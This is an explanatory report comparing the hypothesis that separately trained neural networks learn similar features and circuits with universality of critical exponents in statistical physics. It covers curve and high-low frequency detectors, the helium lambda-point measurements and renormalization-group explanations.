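# Universality of learned features in neural networks compared with universality in statistical physics

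## The two claims called universality

In neural network research, universality is the hypothesis that networks built and trained separately develop similar internal parts. In statistical physics, it is the finding that very different materials, such as a magnet and a fluid, obey the same numerical laws near their critical temperatures. The physics claim is decades older and has an accepted explanation, the renormalization group. The claim about networks took its usual form in 2020, and researchers still disagree about how far it holds.

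### Neural networks and their parts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation.

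Large networks have billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A random number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, so two networks with the same design and data but different seeds end up with different weights. Changing only the seed is about the smallest change one can make when testing whether two networks are alike inside.

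The activations of one layer on one input form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. These vectors, over a set of inputs, make up the layer's representation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in this space. The direction may line up with a single neuron or involve many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that explains networks by their internal computations. It requires that the direction correlate with the property, and also that changing the activation along that direction change the behaviour that goes with the property.

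A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them, which together carry out a computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that gave the universality hypothesis its usual wording, describes one in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In this circuit, a car-detecting neuron takes input from wheel features in the lower part of its patch of the image and window features in the upper part.

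Many neurons are harder to describe, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly so. Olah and colleagues found what looks like superposition in the layer after the car detector, where the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons with several meanings arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

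If features do overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to separate them. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its first half converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z whose entries are nearly all zero. Its second half multiplies z by a dictionary D of directions, each of which is a candidate feature. Training pushes Dz towards h while keeping z sparse. But the autoencoder is trained with its own random seed, and Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the method's failings. A mismatch between two networks' dictionaries may therefore come from the autoencoders and not from the networks.

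### The hypothesis about networks

Olah and colleagues state the hypothesis as follows: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It is the last of three claims that they offered as deliberately speculative. The first two are that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. They modeled the three claims on those that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern cell theory, and the third was badly wrong.

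The claim about neural networks started from a finding that few researchers dispute. The first layer of a vision network trained on natural images nearly always learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular orientation and width. The open question was whether networks also consistently learn the same features in deeper layers, and the same connections between them.

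The two examples are curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries, which in InceptionV1 have a radius of around 60 pixels. Each detector prefers one orientation, and together the family covers the full circle. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail on one side of a patch meets a smooth area on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Unlike curve detectors, which one might have guessed at in advance, high-low frequency detectors came as a surprise.

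The essay shows both kinds of detector in four image classifiers with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The last is a residual network, whose blocks add their output to their input. Olah and colleagues also reported seeing a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene images, instead of the more usual ImageNet.

The evidence that these detectors exist in one network is much stronger than the evidence that they recur in others. The essay gives seven arguments for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Among other things, the researchers synthesised images to make the neurons fire, tested the neurons on drawn curves, read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights, and set weights by hand to reimplement it. For the other networks, the essay mostly shows pictures of neurons that look alike. The researchers called this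 evidence "anecdotal" and said that they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks to give a confident answer.

They also point out that features in different networks might be highly correlated but differ in important ways. A detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies, for example, would fire on many of the same photographs. Earlier studies had found correlated neurons and similar representations in separate networks, but all of those results could be explained this way. To rule this out, researchers would have to characterise several features closely and show that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, they would then have to follow the features over several layers and find the same pattern of weights between them in each model.

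A later article in the same series did part of this for one feature. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. It also breaks down the weights that feed the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network. Each breakdown gave two components, one responding to high frequencies and one to low, and the weights on them were close to mirror images. This is better evidence than matching pictures because it concerns how the feature is built, and a merely correlated feature could easily be built differently. However, it covers only one early-layer feature in one broad type of network. In the version of AlexNet trained on scenes, the article reports only some candidate detectors.

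Olah and colleagues said they would count it as extremely strong evidence if a feature unknown in animals were found first in artificial networks and then in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since described mouse neurons that come fairly close to such detectors. They recorded from the visual cortex, fitted predictive models to the recordings, used the models to synthesise images that should excite a given neuron, and checked the predictions in living animals. The neurons' receptive fields had two parts, one responding to a high-frequency texture anywhere within that part, and the other to a low-frequency pattern in a fixed position. The resemblance is striking, but the study's stated aim was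 to characterise what mouse neurons are insensitive to, which is a looser test than setting out to find a feature that artificial networks had predicted.

According to the essay, the kind of research that makes sense depends on how far the hypothesis is true. The essay compares the study of circuits to cellular biology, and asks what would become of biology if every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Perhaps people would study only the few species that mattered most to them. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in one model after another. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". The essay also allows for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons transfer between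 models. It adds that research on circuits could continue even if the hypothesis failed, since a circuit can be worth understanding even if it occurs in only one network.

In this report, strong universality means that nearly all features and circuits recur across models and can be matched one to one. Partial universality means that some features, or some relations between features, recur while others are particular to a model. Other writers define their terms differently. Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, possibly encoded differently, and strong universality to mean that the representations themselves converge on a shared form. They judge the strong version less supported. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) follows a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, in which strong universality means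 that all models necessarily converge towards the same basic computational units. Weak universality in that review means only that models under the same constraints of task, data and architecture will arrive at similar features. A finding can therefore support "weak universality" as one paper defines it and have little bearing on it as another does.

### Phase transitions and critical exponents

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change from one phase to another, such as between ice, liquid water and steam. When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density drops suddenly, and physicists call a transition with such a jump first-order. The order parameter is the quantity that jumps and whose value distinguishes the phases. For a liquid and its vapour, it is the density minus its value at the critical point.

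In a magnet the order parameter is the magnetization M. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet, and M measures how much these magnets line up. A cold piece of iron can stay magnetized with no outside field. As the iron heats up, M shrinks, reaching zero without a jump at a definite temperature. This is called a continuous transition, and the conditions at which it happens are called a critical point. Fluids have critical points too. In 1869 Thomas Andrews studied carbon dioxide under pressure and found that the difference in density between liquid and gas shrinks as the temperature rises and then disappears. Kadanoff (2010), who helped shape the subject, gives the critical point of carbon dioxide as 31.1 °C and 73 atmospheres in his history of it, *Theories of Matter*.

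Near a critical point, many quantities follow power laws. Let t = (T − Tc)/Tc be the relative distance of the temperature T from the critical temperature Tc. Just below Tc, with no outside field, the magnetization vanishes as

M ∼ |t|^β

and the power β is a critical exponent. If β is one third, for example, then coming eight times closer to the critical temperature halves the magnetization. A second exponent, ν, describes the correlation length ξ, roughly the distance over which a fluctuation in one place goes together with fluctuations elsewhere:

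ξ ∼ |t|^(−ν)

The minus sign means that ξ grows without bound as t goes to zero. At the critical point, fluctuations occur at every length scale, from the spacing of the atoms to the size of the sample. A clear liquid turns milky near its critical point because fluctuations in its density scatter light.

Strictly, these laws describe an infinite system. Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) gives the argument for the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet in which each lattice site holds a spin of +1 or −1 and neighbouring spins tend to have the same value. All the model's thermal properties follow from a sum with one smooth, positive term for each arrangement of the spins. A finite sum of such terms is also smooth, so a sharp transition needs infinitely many spins. In real samples the transition is slightly rounded, but they have so many particles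 that the rounding is usually too small to notice.

### The claim in physics

Universality in physics is the claim that critical exponents depend mainly on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter (whether the magnetization, for example, can point only up or down along one axis, or anywhere in a plane), and not on most other differences between materials. Carbon dioxide near its critical point has the same exponents as a magnet with a single preferred axis and as the three-dimensional Ising model, which is a mathematical construction. Superfluids, which flow without friction, share a different set of exponents with magnets whose magnetization can turn freely in a plane. Physicists call each such set of systems a universality class. Its members share critical exponents because they flow to the same fixed point under the renormalization group, a procedure that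 repeatedly averages out fine detail and rescales what remains. A fixed point is a description that the procedure leaves unchanged. Kadanoff adds that members of a class also share their long-range correlations and the part of the free energy that behaves singularly at the transition. The critical temperature, however, differs from one substance to the next.

### Questions to put to both claims

The two claims can be compared by what stays the same, what varies, in what limit this holds, how precisely it holds, and why.

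Physicists can specify what stays the same by listing exponents. For networks, the candidates include single features, circuits, whole representations and algorithms, and some of these may be universal while others are not. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the 2020 hypothesis "lacks operational specification" and proposes that features recur only up to a rotation of the activation space, so that networks trained from different random seeds can learn the same features along different directions. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models that process computer code. Both models had circuits devoted to the same concepts, but they processed those concepts in different layers and built up the circuits differently from layer to layer. Whether these circuits count as universal therefore depends on which of these properties is compared.

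How much the compared systems differ matters as much. Agreement between two seeds of one design is a much smaller discovery than agreement between a network that reads text and one that classifies photographs, yet the essay's phrase "across models and tasks" covers both. The corresponding comparison in physics is between fluids and magnets, and the theory also predicts that agreement should stop when the dimension or the symmetry changes, because the exponents then change.

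The physical laws become exact in the limit where the system grows without bound and the temperature approaches Tc. Nobody has settled on an equivalent limit for networks. It might involve more neurons, more data or a wider range of tasks, and the choice determines whether a small network that fails to match a large one is evidence against the hypothesis.

The precision of a claim about exponents is easier to judge, because exponents are numbers that one laboratory can measure and another can check. A claim that two features are "analogous" needs a measure of similarity and a threshold, and even then a high score could wrongly match two different features, such as the fur detector and the dog-body detector.

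Physicists explain universality with the renormalization group, which they use to work out which differences between materials become unimportant near a critical point. They can therefore predict a substance's critical exponents before anyone has measured them. To explain universality in neural networks the same way, researchers would need a theory that lets them predict which features of a new model will match those of older ones before anyone examines the new model.

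## Measurements of critical exponents

Physicists can compare a fluid with a magnet because the quantities they measure in one have counterparts in the other. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002) matches the two order parameters, and also matches the fluid's compressibility with the magnet's susceptibility, which is how strongly the magnet responds to a small field. It also turns the Ising model into a crude model of a fluid by treating a spin of +1 as a site that holds a particle and a spin of −1 as an empty site. Real fluids don't sit on a lattice, but if universality holds, they should have exactly the same critical exponents as the Ising model.

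### Fluids and uniaxial magnets

An experiment on a liquid and its vapour usually starts with a sealed cell filled to about the critical density. The experimenter changes the temperature in small steps, and the way the difference between the two densities shrinks gives β. The heat needed for each step gives the specific heat, which varies as |t|^(−α) near the critical point, where α is another critical exponent. Light scattering gives the correlation length and so ν. It also shows how correlations weaken with distance r at the critical point, where in three dimensions they fall off as 1/r^(1+η), with η a small number.

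Binary fluids are pairs of liquids that mix fully on one side of a critical temperature and separate on the other. Their order parameter is the difference in composition between the two layers. Experimenters can study them with much the same methods as carbon dioxide, generally without the high pressure it needs. In uniaxial magnets, which have a single preferred axis, experimenters use neutrons instead of light because neutrons scatter off the spins. Many of these magnets are antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions and the order parameter is the strength of that alternating pattern.

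Rough measurements were enough to refute Landau's theory, the first general theory of these transitions. It neglects fluctuations and predicts that β is one half, but Guggenheim's results on simple fluids in the 1940s put β near one third. Pelissetto and Vicari cite these results, along with Onsager's exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model, as the evidence that Landau's theory is quantitatively wrong. It was unclear for a long time what should replace it. Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, quotes an exchange at a 1970 conference in Kyiv in which T. T. Wu said there was now experimental evidence against the scaling laws.

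Precise values are hard to get because the power laws are exact only in the limit of small t. At larger |t| there are corrections, the largest roughly proportional to the square root of |t|. If its coefficient is about one, this correction is 10% at |t| = 0.01 and still 1% at |t| = 0.0001. Measuring much closer to the critical point is difficult because a fluid there is so compressible that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom than at the top. In a xenon sample only a millimetre high, gravity distorts the results once |t| is below about 0.0001 (Lipa, Nissen and colleagues, 2003, *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point*). Measurements on sulphur hexafluoride in orbit got about ten times closer than those on the ground, but were then limited by how slowly the fluid settles. As a result, many published exponents for fluids are "effective" ones, shifted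 by the corrections, and Lipa and colleagues regard them as only weak support for the theory.

### Measured and computed values

Theorists can calculate the same exponents in several ways. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a large random sample of spin arrangements, weighted by their probability at a given temperature, and averages over them. In the conformal bootstrap, theorists write consistency conditions that correlations at a critical point must satisfy, and rule out every set of exponents that violates them. An older method expands the properties of a model in powers of the inverse temperature. Campostrini, Pelissetto and colleagues (1999) carried that expansion to twentieth order in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state*.

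The table gives critical exponents for the three-dimensional Ising class. The Monte Carlo values come from Hasenbusch (2010). *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions* (Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) lists the results from which the bootstrap values are calculated. Digits in brackets are the uncertainty in the last places, so 0.63(1) means 0.63 ± 0.01. The last column is calculated from ν using the three-dimensional relation α = 2 − 3ν.

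| Method | ν | η | α = 2 − 3ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory measurements (rounded) | 0.63(1) | 0.04(1) | 0.11(3) |
| High-temperature series (Campostrini and colleagues) | 0.63002(23) | 0.0364(4) | 0.1099(7) |
| Monte Carlo (Hasenbusch) | 0.63002(10) | 0.03627(10) | 0.1099(3) |
| Conformal bootstrap (Bonanno and colleagues) | 0.63000(6) | 0.03631(3) | 0.1100(2) |

The calculated exponents agree closely across both methods and models. Campostrini and colleagues got consistent exponents from three models with different microscopic rules. The laboratory values agree with the calculations but are about a hundred times less precise. For actual fluids and magnets, they confirm ν only to a percent or two, and the uncertainty in η is about a quarter of its value. The further digits in the table have been checked only by comparing one calculation with another.

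With ν = 0.630, the specific heat exponent α should be 2 − 3 × 0.630 = 0.11. Haupt and Straub, who made the orbital measurements on sulphur hexafluoride, also found about 0.11, with an uncertainty of nearly 0.03. The uncertainty is large partly because the specific heat rises so slowly. Bringing t a hundred times closer to zero multiplies the correlation length by 100^0.63, or about 18, but multiplies the singular part of the specific heat by only 100^0.11, or about 1.7. The experimenter has to separate this small rise from the fluid's ordinary specific heat, which also changes with temperature.

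A precision of 0.01 in ν is enough to tell many classes apart. In two dimensions, the Ising model has ν = 1 exactly. In three dimensions, ν is about 0.67 for magnets whose magnetization can turn freely in a plane (the XY class). It is about 0.71 for those whose magnetization can point in any direction (the Heisenberg class), according to bootstrap results in *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023). The same review describes crystals that favour certain directions because of their cubic structure. These belong to a separate class, but its exponents are very close to those of the Heisenberg class, so two materials whose exponents match within measurement error may belong to different classes.

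### The helium experiment

The most precise test of the theory uses liquid helium, which is in the XY class. Helium becomes a superfluid at about 2.17 kelvin, a transition called the lambda point because the graph of specific heat around that temperature looks like the Greek letter lambda. Its compressibility grows only weakly near the transition, which reduces the effect of gravity, and its superfluid phase is almost free of temperature differences. These properties help experimenters on the ground reach |t| of about 10^(−7), a thousand times closer to the transition than in most fluids.

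Gravity causes another problem because it makes pressure vary with height, and the transition temperature depends slightly on pressure. In a sample one centimetre high, this smears the transition over about 1.3 microkelvin. A shallower sample has less smearing, but near the transition the correlation length becomes so large that a thin layer stops behaving like bulk liquid. Lipa and colleagues calculate that reducing the smearing to a nanokelvin would take a layer only about a hundredth of a millimetre deep, which is too thin to behave like bulk liquid.

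They therefore took the experiment into orbit on the Space Shuttle Columbia in October 1992. They filled a small copper sphere with helium, warmed it with short pulses of heat, and recorded how far the temperature rose each time. Their thermometers could resolve changes of less than a nanokelvin. Over about ten days they applied 876 pulses, the smallest of which raised the temperature by about a nanokelvin. Cosmic rays kept heating the thermometers and the sample, so the team had to model and correct for this heating. Their data reached to within two nanokelvin of the transition and showed no sign of rounding.

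A well-known earlier measurement on the ground had given α = −0.026(4). Kleinert (2000), in *Theory and Satellite Experiment for Critical Exponent α of λ-Transition*, remarks that this result had embarrassed theorists, who could never get α to be so negative. The shuttle team published a first analysis of its data in 1996 and later corrected a computational error in it. Kleinert gives the corrected value as −0.01056(38). In 2003 Lipa and colleagues published a full reanalysis, which included measurements they had previously rejected because they doubted the calibration, and obtained −0.0127(3).

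That shift is more than five times the uncertainty they had quoted before, and they traced about 90% of it to a better calibration function for the thermometers. When they varied the analysis, changing one term in the fitted formula gave −0.0132, as did leaving out the strongest heat pulses, while most other changes made little difference. They concluded that the systematic errors were now under control. They may be right, but the history of this number is a reason for some caution about its last digit.

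The fit is delicate because α is close to zero. A negative α means that the specific heat should level off at a finite peak, but it approaches that peak very slowly. In the team's best fit, the peak is 460 joules per mole per kelvin, but at |t| = 10^(−9), close to the limit of the experiment, the same formula gives only about 116. Even these data therefore cover only a small part of the rise, and the fitted exponent depends on the exact shape of that part.

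### A disagreement with theory

In 2003 the measured α appeared to agree with theory, since it fell between the two most recent theoretical estimates, −0.0113(10) and −0.0146(8). Later estimates were more precise but further from the measurement. *Theoretical estimates of the critical exponents of the superfluid transition in 4He* (Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues, 2006) combines Monte Carlo simulations with high-temperature series to obtain α = −0.0151(3), and notes that this disagrees with the experiment. Hasenbusch's later simulations gave a similar value.

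Chester, Landry and colleagues (2019) then applied the bootstrap to the problem in *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents*. The calculation took about a million hours of processor time, and its result agrees with the simulations and excludes the shuttle value.

| Source | ν | α |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle experiment, 2003 analysis | 0.6709(1) | −0.0127(3) |
| Monte Carlo and series, 2006 | 0.6717(1) | −0.0151(3) |
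| Monte Carlo, 2019 | 0.67169(7) | −0.0151(2) |
| Conformal bootstrap, 2019 | 0.67175(10) | −0.0153(3) |

Chester and colleagues put the gap between the measured and calculated values of ν at eight standard deviations, counting only the experimental uncertainty. Including the uncertainty of the calculations reduces it to about six, which is still far too large to be chance. The gap is only a little over a tenth of a percent of ν, but it is a much larger fraction of α, because α = 2 − 3ν is close to zero when ν is close to 2/3.

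Rychkov (2020), in *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly*, argues that the bootstrap result should be decisive because its error bar is the range of values that the conditions imposed so far have failed to exclude. Imposing more conditions can shrink this range but cannot move it outside its current limits. A simulation's error bar lacks this guarantee because it includes an estimate of systematic effects, which could be wrong. The argument is strong, but the guarantee depends on the bootstrap's starting assumptions, which Rychkov acknowledges nobody has derived mathematically from statistical mechanics. However, the simulations do not rely on those assumptions, and they give the same exponent.

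The most likely explanation is therefore a problem with the experiment or its analysis, or a physical effect in the helium that the analysis leaves out. Rychkov mentions both possibilities. The raw data are public, and two of the physicists behind the bootstrap calculation told Rychkov that they saw no apparent problem with the fit. The experiment measures α and the calculations give ν, so the discrepancy could also arise if the relation used to compare them, α = 2 − 3ν, fails. Rychkov considers this extremely unlikely because the relation is one of the theory's most basic consequences.

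Measurements of the superfluid density in helium provide some further evidence. This density vanishes at the transition with an exponent that should equal ν, and one group measured it as 0.6705(6), which is also below the computed value, by about two standard deviations. A second group got 0.67016(8), lower still, though the quoted error covers only statistical uncertainty. These results might suggest that the shuttle's thermometers are not the only source of the problem. However, Lipa and colleagues point out that the data in both experiments depart systematically from the fitted curves, so the true errors may be larger than stated.

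Nobody appears to have resolved the discrepancy since. Recent work has been mainly computational. *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling* (2025) is about removing the corrections that limit simulations of the XY class. *Tensor renormalization group approach to critical phenomena via symmetry-twisted partition functions* (2026) uses another numerical method to obtain a value of ν consistent with the Monte Carlo and bootstrap values, but with a much larger error. A second experiment is still missing. Lipa and colleagues warned in 2003 that the cost made independent verification unlikely for quite some time.

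Helium provides an exacting test of universality in physics. Theorists can calculate ν for a simplified model to four decimal places and expect a real liquid to match it, so even a discrepancy of a tenth of a percent needs explaining. Universality also implies that a magnet in the XY class should have the same ν as helium. No measurement on a magnet comes close to the precision of the helium experiments, but one that did would help locate the error. A value of 0.6717 would suggest that the error is in the helium experiments, and 0.6709 that it is in the theory.

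## How the renormalization group explains shared exponents

The renormalization group explains why a fluid, a magnet and a lattice model should have the same exponents, which measurements alone don't do. It compares the systems after removing their fine detail.

### Blocking and rescaling

In the Ising model, two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. The probability of an arrangement depends on J and the temperature T only through the ratio K = J/T, with T in units of energy. It is proportional to exp(K Σ s_i s_j), where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. A large K means a strong coupling or a low temperature.

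Kadanoff introduced the first version of the procedure in 1966. His illustration divides 81 spins into nine blocks of nine and gives each block a new spin, which points the way most spins in the block do. For each arrangement of the block spins, one then adds up the probabilities of all the original arrangements that would produce it. This gives a probability distribution for the block spins, and its logarithm gives a new energy function with new couplings. The blocks are three times as far apart as the original spins were, so the last step is to triple the unit of length. The result is a lattice like the original, and the procedure can start again.

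Blocking preserves large-scale behaviour. If each step triples the lattice spacing, correlations that extend over 90 of the original spacings extend over 30 of the new ones, then 10 after the next step. At the critical point, the correlation length is infinite, so it stays infinite after every step.

Blocking changes the form of the energy function, although Kadanoff assumed it would not. Even if the original spins interact only with their nearest neighbours, the block spins also interact along diagonals and in groups of four. Around 1970 Kenneth Wilson turned blocking into a general method by keeping every coupling that could appear. A system is then a point **K** = (K₁, K₂, ...) in a space of possible couplings, and each round of blocking moves it to a new point **K**′ = R(**K**). The system's path over many rounds is its renormalization-group flow. The notation follows *Real Space Renormalization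 in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013).

### Fixed points and exponents

A fixed point **K*** satisfies **K*** = R(**K***). Its correlation length must stay the same when divided by three, so it is either zero or infinite. It is zero when the spins are independent or all aligned, and infinite at a critical fixed point.

Near a fixed point, one can find combinations of couplings that each change by a simple factor. If b is the factor by which the spacing grows, a small deviation u becomes

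u′ = b^y u

The deviation is relevant if y is positive, because it grows with each round. If y is negative, the deviation shrinks and is irrelevant. If y is zero, it keeps its size and is marginal. Efrati and colleagues get the values of y from the matrix of derivatives of R at the fixed point.

The critical fixed point of an ordinary magnet has two relevant deviations, one in temperature and one in the external field, so an experimenter has to adjust both to reach the critical point. Differences in lattice shape or in the strength of diagonal couplings are mostly irrelevant deviations. Two magnets, each at its own critical temperature, start at different points and flow to the same **K***, much as averages of many independent random numbers approach a bell curve whatever their original distribution.

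The exponent ν follows from the rate at which the temperature deviation t grows. After n rounds it has become b^(ny) t. Suppose one stops when it reaches a fixed size, say 0.1. By then the irrelevant deviations have nearly vanished, so every member of the universality class is at about the same point and has about the same correlation length, ξ₀ spacings. In the original units the correlation length is b^n ξ₀. Since b^n = (0.1/t)^(1/y),

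ξ ∼ t^(−1/y), and so ν = 1/y

The microscopic couplings determine the critical temperature and the constant in front of the power law, but the exponent depends only on R near **K***. The other exponents follow similarly from the two relevant values of y, which leads to relations such as α = 2 − 3ν. Irrelevant deviations that have not died out cause the corrections that complicate experiments on fluids. In the three-dimensional Ising class, the slowest of these to die out has y of about −0.8, which gives a correction that scales roughly as the square root of |t|.

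### A worked example

Nobody can carry out the blocking exactly for the two-dimensional Ising model, but the Migdal–Kadanoff approximation takes only a few lines. Ueda (2024), in *Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations*, derives it for a square lattice whose spacing doubles in each round. The first step ignores the spin at the centre of each new, larger square and doubles the strength of the bonds that remain, from K to 2K. The second step sums over the spin s₂ that lies halfway between two surviving spins s₁ and s₃:

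Σ exp[2K s₂(s₁ + s₃)] = 2 cosh[2K(s₁ + s₃)]

This equals 2 cosh 4K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between them would make agreement more likely by a factor of exp(2K′). Setting this factor equal to cosh 4K gives

K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K

The table follows two systems whose initial couplings differ by about 3%.

| Rounds of blocking | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
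| Weaker initial coupling | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.269 | 0.211 | 0.096 | 0.005 |
| Stronger initial coupling | 0.310 | 0.320 | 0.348 | 0.437 | 0.745 | 1.943 |

The first system flows towards independent spins and the second towards full alignment. Between them is a fixed point at K* ≈ 0.305, where cosh 4K* = exp(2K*). The slope of the map there is dK′/dK = 2 tanh 4K* ≈ 1.68, so a small deviation grows by 68% each time the spacing doubles. Therefore

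ν = ln 2 / ln 1.68 ≈ 1.34

The exact value of ν is 1 and the exact critical coupling is 0.4407, so the approximation puts ν about 34% too high and the critical temperature about 45% too high.

The error in ν is more serious because ν should be the same under any valid blocking rule. The position of the fixed point has no direct physical meaning and would depend on the rule even in an exact treatment. In practice, the calculated ν depends heavily on what the calculation leaves out. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) sums out alternate spins instead, adds the resulting diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one and drops the four-spin coupling. This gives K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K, with a fixed point at 0.507. The spacing grows by a factor of √2 in each round, so ν is about 0.93. This rough approximation underestimates ν and the previous one overestimates it, and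 neither calculation shows how large its error is.

Efrati and colleagues therefore want approximations that improve with more work. They found that an older method, which also moves couplings around, gives reasonably accurate exponents in its simplest form but probably doesn't improve with more work. Newer methods store the couplings in arrays of numbers called tensors. According to *Three-dimensional real space renormalization group with well-controlled approximations* (2024), this formulation provides a natural measure of its approximation error.

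The Migdal–Kadanoff formula is also exact, but for a different lattice. That lattice is built by replacing a single bond with two doubled bonds in a row, then repeating the replacement on every new bond. Summing over the most recently added spins undoes one round and gives K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K. Each round doubles the length of the lattice and quadruples the number of bonds, as in two dimensions. The spins have the usual up-down symmetry and interact only with their neighbours, yet ν is 1.34. But the lattice is not uniform, since some sites have far more neighbours than others. Efrati and colleagues include spatial homogeneity among their conditions for the usual critical behaviour, and this lattice shows that the condition is needed.

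### What determines the class

For uniform systems with no marginal deviation, the class usually depends on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the interactions. The approximation shows roughly how dimension matters. According to *Continued functions and critical exponents* (2023), moving the bonds strengthens them by a factor of 2^(d−1) in d dimensions. In one dimension the factor is 1 and the map becomes K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K. K′ is always smaller than K, so there is no transition above zero temperature. In three dimensions the map becomes K′ = ½ ln cosh 8K, and ν is about 1.06. The true value is 0.63, so the approximation is less accurate than in two dimensions, but it does change ν in the right direction.

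Symmetry matters because blocking preserves it. If flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, a blocking rule that treats up and down alike can't produce a coupling that favours one of them. Magnets whose magnetization can point anywhere in a plane have a different symmetry, so they have a different set of allowed couplings and a different critical fixed point. A real fluid lacks exact symmetry between its liquid and vapour, but near the critical point this affects only the corrections to scaling. Pelissetto and Vicari note that fluids have some corrections that magnets don't.

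Range matters because an interaction that weakens slowly enough with distance connects distant blocks directly, and blocking does not remove it. This is easier to study in percolation, a simpler model in which each connection between points is open or closed at random. The transition is the appearance of an infinite cluster of connected points. If connections of any length are possible but their probability falls exponentially with distance, universality implies the same exponents as when only neighbours can connect. Angel, de la Riva and colleagues (2026) proved part of this in two dimensions in *Continuity of the phase transition for long-range Bernoulli percolation with exponential decay*. They showed that the transition is continuous, as it is when only neighbours can connect, but this doesn't establish that the exponents agree.

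The critical coupling is not universal. For the Ising model it is 0.441 on the square lattice and 0.275 on the triangular lattice, but *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) gives the exponents β = 1/8 and ν = 1 for both. The amplitudes, the constants in front of the power laws, also differ, but some of their ratios are universal, such as the ratio of the correlation lengths at equal distances above and below the critical temperature.

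### The eight-vertex model

In 1971 Rodney Baxter solved a two-dimensional model whose exponents change continuously with its couplings. It is called the eight-vertex model because it allows eight arrangements of arrows at each lattice point. It is equivalent to two Ising models on interlocking lattices, joined by a coupling K₄ that acts on groups of four spins, two from each lattice. When the two Ising models are alike, Baxter's solution amounts to

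ν = π/(2μ), where tan(μ/2) = exp(2K₄)

With K₄ = 0, the two models are independent and ν = 1, as expected. With K₄ = 0.1, ν is about 0.89, and with K₄ = −0.1 it is about 1.14. The dimension, symmetry and range are the same in both cases, so the difference in ν looked like a counterexample to universality.

Kadanoff and Franz Wegner explained it in the same year. At the critical point of the two-dimensional Ising model, the correlation between the energies at two places falls as 1/r², so each energy density scales as 1/length. The new coupling multiplies the energy densities of the two models, and the product scales as 1/length². Adding this up over an area, which scales as length², leaves no net change:

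y = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0

The coupling is therefore marginal. In this model it stays marginal even when it is no longer small, so there is a line of fixed points instead of a single one, and ν varies along the line. The ratio β/ν is 1/8 at every point on the line, so some universality remains.

In three dimensions the corresponding calculation gives y = 3 − 1.41 − 1.41, or about 0.17. The coupling then grows and carries the system away from the original fixed point, so we would not expect a line of this kind. The explanation came after Baxter's solution, but it is much better than an exception added to save the theory, because physicists can apply its test before they know a model's exponents.

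### What has been proved

Much of this explanation is still unproven, including the existence of the flow. Aernout van Enter, Roberto Fernández and Alan Sokal showed in the 1990s that blocking can produce a probability distribution that no well-behaved energy function would give, so there is no **K**′. This happens for several common blocking rules, even starting from the ordinary Ising model at low temperature. Arz (2026), in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*, points out that only a few of the known failures occur at or above the critical temperature. Whether R exists at the critical point is still unknown. Arz avoids the problem by working with sequences of finite lattices, on which every distribution without zero probabilities has an energy function. However, Arz has not yet proved that a critical fixed point exists.

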